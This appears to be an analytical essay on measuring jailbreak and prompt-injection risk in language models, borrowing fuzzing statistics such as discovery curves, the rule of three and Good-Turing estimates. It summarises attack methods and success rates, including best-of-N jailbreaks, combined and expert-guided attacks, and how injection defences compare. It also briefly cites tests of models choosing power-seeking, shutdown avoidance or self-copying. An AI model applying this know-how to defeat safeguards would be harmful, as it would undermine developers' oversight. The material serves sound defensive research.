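The "known" bugs that a larger fleet of machines finds so quickly are also the easy ones, since a smaller fleet had already found them. A request that has withstood 10,000 attempts is much more like an undiscovered bug, because although everyone can read the request, nobody knows how rare a successful attempt is, or whether one is possible.

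This argument is right about the curves, and it shows that "known against unknown" poorly describes why they differ. But it doesn't help a developer who faces an attacker with one goal. That attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for their one request, however long the other requests on the list take, so the "exponential cost" doesn't protect the developer against them.

### Repeating, fixing and needing only one success

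Successful best-of-N prompts are much harder to reproduce than crashes, and a single count can't capture both discovery and reliability. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures them separately, as the number of distinct validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time and the rate at which they can be triggered again. The reproduction rate hardly matters to an attacker who needs one answer, but it matters a lot to a developer checking whether a fix has worked, because an unreliable prompt can fail several times in a row even without a fix.

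The larger difference is in how a fix affects other failures. A programmer who repairs one bug sets its p to zero, which removes one term from the sum, and, barring accidents, leaves the others unchanged. Training a model to resist one kind of attack also changes its behavior elsewhere, sometimes for the worse. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a prompt injection experiment in which researchers trained a model on automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. After a change like that, a developer can't simply subtract the fixed failures from the old curve, because other values of p have changed too and only a new test can measure them.

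An attacker needs only one success, while a defender must prevent them all. This also applies to software, where one exploitable bug may be enough, but the two cases differ in whether successes are interchangeable. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer from the HarmBench list needs to succeed only on the easiest request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 in plain text on the first attempt. If the attacker wants one particular answer, the chance of success on each attempt is that request's p.

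An attacker who needs several answers for one plan is less likely to succeed. Böhme and Falk note that finding every species in a given set is about as hard as finding the hardest one. If a plan needed answers to five requests picked at random from the list, 10,000 attempts at each would produce all five about 29% of the time (0.78^5), although 78% of single requests succeed. An ASR averaged over separate requests therefore overstates the danger from plans with many necessary steps and greatly understates the chance that an attacker gets at least one answer.

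### What would count as a distinct failure

To draw a true discovery curve for a language model, a tester needs to know when two failures are the same. Exact prompts are too fine a unit, because changing one letter would count as a new failure. Requests are easy to count, but the tester chose which ones to include, so the total doesn't measure how many failures the model has.

A high success rate can hide a lack of variety in the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one model to provoke offensive replies from another. The trained model succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its test questions contained the word "invisible".

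*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a red-teaming system for AI agents that counts distinct failures. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, a method of injection and the place where the injected text appears, such as a calendar entry. One part of the system explores new combinations, and another exploits those that look promising. Used alone, the exploiting part had a higher success rate than the exploring part, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities against 81. Together they had a success rate of 52.4% and found 96 distinct vulnerabilities.

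The choice of unit also changes which defence looks better. In one study, He and colleagues tested PI-Guard, a model that detects injections, and MELON, which reruns a task with the user's request masked to see which actions don't depend on it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, PI-Guard cut the attack success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON cut it only to 51.0%. But according to Damianakis and Psounis, MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12.5%. They add that neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

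Damianakis and Psounis themselves count techniques, using a published taxonomy that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their system tries every sub-technique, and against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B it made more than 90% of the techniques work at least once. No competing system got above 65%, although one of them broke more scenarios at equal cost. Counting techniques from a fixed list is useful for comparing attackers, but it can't measure the open-ended search for techniques that aren't on the list. Damianakis and Psounis also say that the field still lacks a shared standard for what makes a technique different.

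*AutoRedClaw* (2026) comes closer to a discovery curve. It plots the number of combinations of risk category and attack strategy covered against the number of attack samples generated, and coverage was still growing at the end. The categories again limit how far the curve can rise, so it would eventually flatten even if the agent kept finding new failures.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) avoids a fixed list by clustering models' wrong answers after the fact. It finds that models with higher error rates have more clusters (a correlation of 0.864) and takes this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be so, but a larger sample of failures will usually contain more kinds even if the underlying variety is the same. Comparing models at an equal number of failures would separate the two explanations. Damianakis and Psounis make this check when they compare attackers.

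A more promising definition is based on the repair. Software developers generally treat two crashes as one bug if the same fix removes both. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It separates four things people often conflate: individual failures, the categories researchers sort them into, the underlying failure modes, and the interventions that remove them. A single intervention, such as letting a model run code, can remove several categories of error at once. For jailbreaks, a species would then be a group of successes that disappear together after one change to the model or its safeguards. Counting this way takes a lot of work, since someone has to make the change and test again. The side effects of training would also blur the boundaries between groups, but the resulting count would still be useful to a developer.

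Arbuzov and colleagues also propose a logarithmic law for the errors of language models in a fixed application, such as reviewing contracts. After T observed failures, the number of known failure modes is at most A + σ·ln T, until there are no new ones left to find. If the number of known modes grows as fast as this limit allows, then with their planning value of σ = 1.85, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. The number of failures needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of modes found, as Böhme and Falk report for bugs found by fuzzing.

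The evidence for the law is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues call it a postulate, and they took σ from the final totals of published error taxonomies, which had roughly 8 to 20 categories for about 10,000 to 300,000 failures. Assuming A = 0, 17 categories from 10,000 failures would give 17/ln(10,000) ≈ 1.85. The shape of a curve can't be determined from one total per taxonomy, and the narrow range of 8 to 20 may reflect how many categories people find convenient. These taxonomies also cover errors in mathematics, code and similar tasks, where nobody was attacking the model.

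The alternative they mention is Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. This corresponds to a b of about −0.5 in the family of curves above. With an exponent of 0.5, going from 17 known failure modes to 22 would take 1.7 times as many failures, compared with 15 times under the logarithmic law.

Arbuzov and colleagues say that one could decide between them by drawing ever larger samples of failures from one fixed application and counting the distinct failure modes in each. Nobody appears to have published a curve of these counts for jailbreaks.

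## What a test that finds nothing says about a larger attacker

A developer whose test found no failures has no discovery curve to extend and knows only how many attempts were made. Residual risk is the chance of a failure that remains after testing has found nothing, or nothing more. In fuzzing research, it is usually the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. For a safety claim, it must cover the whole attacker budget, B, which is the number of attempts an attacker can make. The calculations here assume that the attacker uses the tester's search method, so p, the chance that one attempt finds a failure, is the same for both.

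### From clean attempts to an attacker's chances

If each attempt independently has probability p of finding something, the chance that n attempts find nothing is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after n attempts that find nothing, a tester can rule out any p above 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 such attempts, the upper bound on p is about 1/333.

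The bound is not very reassuring, because if p is 3/n, an attacker who also makes n attempts has a 95% chance of success. To limit an attacker with B attempts to a 5% chance, p must be no more than about 0.051/B, which requires n to be about 58 times B. Against an attacker with 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 580,000 attempts on the same request without a success.

The rule of three takes the highest p that the test could not rule out and treats it as the true one. A tester can instead average over the possible values of p, but only after stating how likely each was before the test. Statisticians call this starting assumption a prior. With a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean attempts, the chance that B more will also fail is then

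∫ (1 − p)^(n+B) dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + B + 1), for p from 0 to 1

The attacker's chance of success is therefore B/(n + B + 1), which is 5% when n is about 19B.

Another possible prior is a Beta distribution with α = 0.28, the exponent of the power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls as N^(−0.28), so about (n/(n + B))^0.28 of the requests that survive n attempts also survive B more. After n failed attempts, an attacker who makes B more has a 5% chance of success if n is about 5B.

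| Attacker budget | Chance of success at the 95% upper bound | With a uniform prior | With a Beta prior, α = 0.28 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B = n/100 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| B = n/10 | 26% | 9% | 2.6% |
| B = n | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| B = 10n | almost 100% | 91% | 49% |
| Clean attempts needed for 5% | 58B | 19B | 5B |

The rule of three assumes only that attempts are independent and that p stays constant. It needs the largest test because it assumes nothing about how strong the model is. The uniform prior is quite pessimistic, although it looks neutral, because it puts only a 0.1% chance on p being below 1/1000 before the test starts. Under a Beta prior with α = 0.28 and β = 1, that chance is 14%, so a clean test is much more likely to mean that the request is hard to break.

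For requests drawn at random from the HarmBench list, the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit the Beta prior better than the uniform prior. After 1,000 attempts, 37.3% of the requests were still unbroken, and after 10,000 attempts, 22.0% were. The 9,000 further attempts therefore broke 41% of the remaining requests, or about half after correcting for the resampling described earlier. The Beta prior predicts 48% and the uniform prior 90%.

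A developer whose model has resisted every attempt can't make this check. Estimating α, as in SABER, requires some successful attacks, so the developer has to use a value from another model or another list. A low value makes the required test suspiciously small. With α = 0.05, a test of about 0.6B attempts would be enough for the developer to claim safety against an attacker with a larger budget than the test itself.

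There is also a guarantee that needs no prior and a much smaller test than 58B. For any fixed p, the chance that the test comes out clean and the attacker then succeeds is

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^B]

If n is 7B, the probability that the test finds nothing and the attacker then succeeds never exceeds 5%, because the test usually catches the failure when p is large and the attacker usually fails when p is small. But this guarantee covers all of the developer's tests, including those that find something, so we can infer little from it about the risk after a clean test. At the p where the joint probability is largest, 39% of tests are clean, and after each of those the attacker has a 12.5% chance of succeeding.

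All these figures are for a single request. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and none succeeds. Pooling the 159,000 attempts gives an upper bound of about 1/53,000 on the average p, but all the risk could lie in one request, whose p could still be as high as 1/333. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer is also more likely to succeed than one who needs a specific answer. If 35 requests remain unbroken, and each has a 5% chance of being broken within B attempts, an attacker who can make B attempts on each has an 83% chance of breaking at least one.

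Every bound in the table is weaker if the grader misses successful attacks. If it recognizes only half of the harmful answers, n attempts with no detected success give the same bound as n/2 attempts with a grader that misses none.

### The Good-Turing estimate

A fuzzing campaign that finds no crashes still records which parts of the code each input reached. Statisticians can use these records to estimate the chance that the next input will do something new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces this method through its origins in Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher.

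Suppose a fuzzer has sent 100 inputs to a program. Seventy took path A through the code, 20 took path B, seven took path C, and one each took paths D, E and F. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once (singletons) divided by the number of inputs, here 3/100.

This works because any of the 100 inputs could equally have come last. The last input's path would have been new only if no other input took it, which is true of three inputs in 100. In the notation used for discovery curves, the chance that the next input takes a new path after n inputs is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected number of singletons is n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum, so the share of singletons estimates the chance of a new path even when the pᵢ are unknown.

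Böhme's *STADS* brought the estimate to fuzzing. An input that exposes a new vulnerability also counts as a new species, so the chance of discovering any new species is an upper bound on the chance of discovering a new vulnerability. In his main example, AFL ran for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo without a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had 447 singleton paths, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had 95, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Estimates based on the time since the last new path were far less stable, and during the first day they could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds.

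These are chances for a single input. An attacker who repeated the whole 24-hour search could expect up to 95 new paths, and the estimate doesn't rule out that some of them crash. The rule of three requires a constant p, which AFL doesn't have because it is a greybox fuzzer. If the rule did apply, finding no crash in 124.8 million inputs would put the chance of a crash below 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per input, about a thirtieth of the estimated chance of a new path. Unlike the rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate shows whether the search is still reaching new code.

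*STADS* also estimates the number of undiscovered species as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of singletons and f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. For libjpeg-turbo, it gave roughly 1,430 undiscovered paths after 12 hours, which was too high, since AFL found only about 450 more by the end of the week. After 24 hours it gave 107, which was too low, since AFL found about 300 more. Böhme found that the estimate became more accurate in longer campaigns, but a tester who stopped after a day would have underestimated how many paths remained.

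### Newer estimators

The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high when one input reaches many new pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program in which a rare input, the hundredth, runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated "probability" of something new becomes 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

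They tested the change on eight real programs with a blackbox version of AFL++, and the median error fell to about a fifth. The table shows one run each on the font library Freetype and the image library libpng. "Inputs with a singleton" is their new count. "New in an equal run" is the number of inputs that reached new code when the fuzzer made the same number of attempts again. The estimate tries to predict this number.

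| Time | Freetype: singletons | Inputs with a singleton | New in an equal run | libpng: singletons | Inputs with a singleton | New in an equal run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 | 59 | 44 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 | 31 | 26 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The Freetype results are also evidence for the logarithmic law. The law implies that the density of species is c/p. The expected number of singletons is then always c, so each doubling of the search yields about the same number of finds. For Freetype, the last column stays between 47 and 68 for a whole day. For libpng, it drops from 27 to 3, as it would if there were fewer hard species than easy ones.

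For bugs, even the improved estimate is a loose upper bound, because most newly reached code contains no bugs. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the actual residual risk, compared with between 124 and 3,557 times for the Good-Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme call this an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but their table shows factors of about 3 to 20. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time but does not create false confidence.

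### Searches that learn

The opposite error occurs with greybox fuzzers. Suppose a fuzzer needs a million inputs on average to reach some checkpoint in a program, and each input it tries from there has a one in a thousand chance of triggering a crash. If it reaches the checkpoint on its millionth input without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on the chance that the next input triggers one. But if the fuzzer keeps working from the checkpoint, that chance is now one in a thousand. The bound is too low because it is based on inputs generated before the fuzzer could work from the checkpoint.

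*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analysed this adaptive bias and found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

They proposed two kinds of correction, which Lee and Böhme later tested. The Reset estimator counts only singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved a new starting point. Its results in these tests were at least a hundred times too low on every program. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate count for each starting point and averages the results according to how often the fuzzer uses each one. It was typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times when it counted inputs instead of singletons. The results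 ranged from roughly twice too high on the database SQLite to nearly 700 times on JsonCpp, a library for reading JSON. Developers can use these overestimates safely, but many would find them too pessimistic to be very useful.

Repeating the entire search avoids the problem. Suppose the attacker will run a greybox fuzzer for a week from a given set of starting inputs. The tester can run that same week-long search 59 times independently, each time from those inputs. If each search had at least a 5% chance of finding a bug, the chance that all 59 found nothing would be below 5%. This is the 58B rule with rounding, and it holds however p changes within a week. The same argument covers human attackers who learn from refusals, if the tester can recruit 59 people with the same skill, time and information as the attacker. The runs must not share discoveries, because they would then amount to one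 large search.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model has no obvious equivalent of code coverage, and a clean test yields no harmful answers to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the probability that a fixed query produces a given behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that gets a refusal may still have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and a developer with access to the model's probabilities can measure that chance without waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

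The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries. It gives each test query the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the query's elicitation probability. For the ten highest scores, it then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach. The straight line is justified by extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and a straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution.

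If the line holds, −ln p for the most dangerous of n queries falls as a power of n. Hughes and colleagues fitted the same form to a different quantity, the attack success rate. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has cut −ln p by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest p will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

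Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for help making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers split these queries into test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a keyword within it, instead of generating answers and grading them.

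They forecast the risk of the worst query and how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with one answer per query. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
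|---|---:|---:|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| At least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. These large misses seriously weaken a safety claim, because the developer doesn't know in advance which forecasts will fail.

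The forecasts underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, so the Gumbel method's tendency to overestimate suits a cautious developer. The baseline's poor results are not evidence against Biroli's log-normal law, because Biroli assumed a bell curve for ln p across different requests, while the baseline assumed one for the score −ln(−ln p) across different wordings of the same kind of request.

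In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. The probabilities were much larger than in the main experiments, which makes it easier to get a small error on this scale.

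The method also worked for behavior that no attacker was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer sets before a conversation, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the bad option above 50%, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in practice.

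A red team can use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. In 223 comparisons between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, the forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

For a safety claim, the method's main advantage is that it can distinguish between two tests that both found nothing. After 1,000 queries with one harmless answer each, the rule of three gives the same bound whether the most dangerous query had an elicitation probability of one in a billion or one in a hundred. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses a similar approach to estimate how much larger a difference in a program's behavior a longer search would find.

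Every forecast assumes that the deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the misuse experiments, the same model wrote both from the same instructions. The simulated attackers did not adapt, but Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their largest extrapolations covered only about three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

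### A small attacker against a large tester

The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that an attacker with a tiny fraction of the tester's budget can still win, although the table of attacker budgets suggests that such an attacker has little chance. He imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year.

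With a million bugs, testing finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in that time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but Anderson's assumptions give a tenth of each figure. In ten million hours, at one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian finds 10,000 bugs. The chance that they include Paddy's is ten million divided by a billion, or 1%.

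The correction strengthens the argument. If Brian did no testing, Paddy would have a 63.2% chance of finding at least one bug in a year. If Brian finds and fixes 10,000 bugs first, Paddy's chance falls to 62.8%. To lower it to 5%, Brian would have to test for about three billion hours, three million times as many as Paddy.

Anderson's argument is consistent with the rule that 58B clean attempts are enough, because Brian's test is never clean. In 58,000 hours he would find about 58 bugs, so he could not use the rule of three to claim that Paddy has at most a 5% chance of finding one. The argument applies to a defender who repairs bugs one at a time and treats the number of repairs as progress.

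Brian could also see his problem in the Good-Turing estimate. He would have found nearly all of his 10,000 bugs exactly once, which implies that he would still be finding a new one about every 1,000 hours. A developer who blocks individual jailbreak prompts is in a similar position if each new prompt differs from all earlier ones.

The weakest assumption is that all the bugs are equally hard to find. If difficulty varies widely, Paddy mostly finds easy bugs, and Brian has usually found those already. On the logarithmic curve implied by Google's five bugs in Böhme and Falk's example, an attacker with one ten-thousandth of the tester's effort would expect to find only about 0.0001 new bugs, compared with 0.99 in Anderson's example.

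Anderson considers three ways out of this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs only 100 helpers to make up for it. A single fix, such as a new compiler, may remove a large share of the bugs. Or engineers may make the critical part of the system small enough to find all its bugs, though he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely. The last two would help far more than additional testing, because they reduce the number of rare bugs all at once instead of one by one.

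Security experts disagree about how many vulnerabilities remain in real software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes Dan Geer's view that they are scarce enough for someone to corner the market. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones greatly improves security. Spring argues from the theory of computation that the supply is practically unlimited. No general method can decide every question about what a program will do, so nobody can expect to list every vulnerability. He recommends investing in quick patches and in systems that can withstand attacks.

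Paddy's search can be hard even with an unlimited supply of vulnerabilities, because their total probability of being found can be tiny if each is much harder to find than the one before. The rate at which a search finds new vulnerabilities is more useful to a defender than their total number, and easier to measure.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers of safety-critical software faced these limits decades before anyone tested a language model. Flight control software was required to fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, recalls the controversy over whether anyone could achieve or measure such a figure. By the rule of three, demonstrating it with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

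In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate the falling failure rate of a program as its developers fix bugs, still require excessive testing.

They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which combines separately written versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case once in ten billion. But programmers may make the same mistakes, so their versions' failures may not be independent, and confirming the combined rate by direct testing would take about 30 billion cases without a joint failure.

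Engineers have other evidence besides tests, such as careful design and experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that combining different kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone, but that the gain is too small to solve the problem.

The conclusion from a clean test depends heavily on other evidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure from a system's design that p is exactly zero, and otherwise consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 1,000 clean attempts, the chance that p is not zero is only about 1 in 9,000, so even an attacker with an unlimited budget has at most that chance of succeeding. But if the flawed designs instead follow the Beta prior with α = 0.28 and β = 1, the chance is 1.4%, more than a hundred times as high. Both results also depend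 on the initial 90%, which 1,000 clean attempts can't justify.

Testing is still useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest levels of reliability.

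Testing a claim about one attacker's chances can be affordable. At the quarter of a cent per attempt estimated earlier for GPT-4o, the 580,000 clean attempts needed against an attacker with 10,000 attempts would cost about $1,450 per request. If the claim had to cover a billion attempts by all attackers together, the rule of three would require 58 billion clean attempts, costing about $145 million per request. Using α = 0.28 from an older model would cut this to about $12 million, but the safety claim would then depend on an assumption that the clean test cannot check.

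Applying a test's result to a larger attacker also requires that the attacker's inputs come from the same distribution as the tester's, however cheap each attempt is. *STADS* limits its statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. If none of those inputs can trigger a bug, then p, the chance that a single input triggers it, is zero in the test, even if another tool could find the bug easily. The Microsoft blog post *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that the distribution of p depends more on the fuzzer than on the product it tests.

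## Attackers who search differently, and defences that change the curve

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the exponential cost of fuzzing meant in practice, several replied that this cost applied to one fuzzer, not to everyone looking for bugs. Cornelius Aschermann wrote that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce it "by orders of magnitude". His example was a grammar fuzzer, which uses the format of valid inputs to reach more code with a fraction of the computing power.

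A new fuzzer that finds every bug 100 times faster has the same effect as 100 times as many machines. In Google's example, it would find five more bugs, moving the attacker further along the same curve. The gains can be much larger. In the toy program that crashes on "bad!", coverage feedback cut the number of tries from four billion to 10,000, equivalent to nearly 19 doublings of machines. At Google's rate of 0.75 bugs per doubling, an equal gain on every bug would expose about 14 more.

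A method that changes which bugs are easy to find is worse for the defender. A bug that a fuzzer triggers once in a trillion inputs may be obvious to someone who reads the code. The fuzzer's discovery curve then can't show how easily someone reading the code would find that bug, however long the fuzzer has run.

### AI-found flaws in heavily fuzzed software

AI systems now search this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving a copy of the model a program and its source code and asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, and runs the program to check. They assign each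 copy a different file, starting with those the model rates as most likely to contain flaws.

One result was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, one of the programs Böhme and Falk had fuzzed with AFL. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice". Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame has 65,536, a real slice gets the reserved number and the program writes outside its memory. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If those runs were independent, the chance of triggering the flaw would be below about one in 1.7 million per run, by the rule of three. That bound may well hold for the inputs the tools generated, but it doesn't apply to an input designed by someone who has noticed the reserved number.

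In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the fairer price. An AI search is still random and has its own discovery curve.

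Carlini and colleagues also ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. The newer model roughly doubled the number of simple crashes, but the proportional increase in severe ones was far larger.

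These results don't compare AI with fuzzing at equal cost, because nobody spent another $20,000 on fuzzing the same code. But the logarithmic law predicts that a little more fuzzing, after years of it, would find very few new bugs. In FFmpeg, several hundred runs of the model, costing about $10,000, found several other important flaws. That is hard to explain unless the bugs that are easy for the model to find are different from the ones that are easy for fuzzers.

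Discoveries rose quickly once other organizations had the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month, and that several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A new release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

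Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those by late May and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. If that rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

A new discovery curve should start with a burst like this. Under the logarithmic law, the rate of discovery is inversely proportional to the effort already spent, so a new method finds flaws quickly at first, even in code where the old one has become very slow. If AI searches follow a similar law, the surge should fade as the flaws this model can easily find run out, until a better model starts another curve.

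### Better searches against language models

Attackers of language models can also change their method. Hughes and colleagues combined their random text alterations with another published jailbreak method and tested the result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random alterations alone had needed about 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of the requests. The combination needed 274, about 22 times fewer, although the paper reports a 28-fold improvement. The second method adds text to every prompt, so the cost in money falls by less than the number of attempts.

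On the power-law curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 274 ordinary attempts give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 51%. If the combined attack follows a curve with the same exponent, 10,000 attempts would break about 90% of the requests instead of 78%. But the exponent may change, since a stronger attack changed the shape of the curve as well as its height in experiments by Halder and colleagues.

An attacker can also use a model trained to write jailbreaks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tested Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to make its jailbreaks varied, against GPT-4.1-mini. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 93.3% of the requests within 50 attempts each, slightly more than random text alterations did within 1,000. But the other trained attacker in that experiment did worse than the random alterations.

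Human expertise had an even larger effect in a July 2026 study. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 published or in-house building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of serious misuse.

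| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-guided | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

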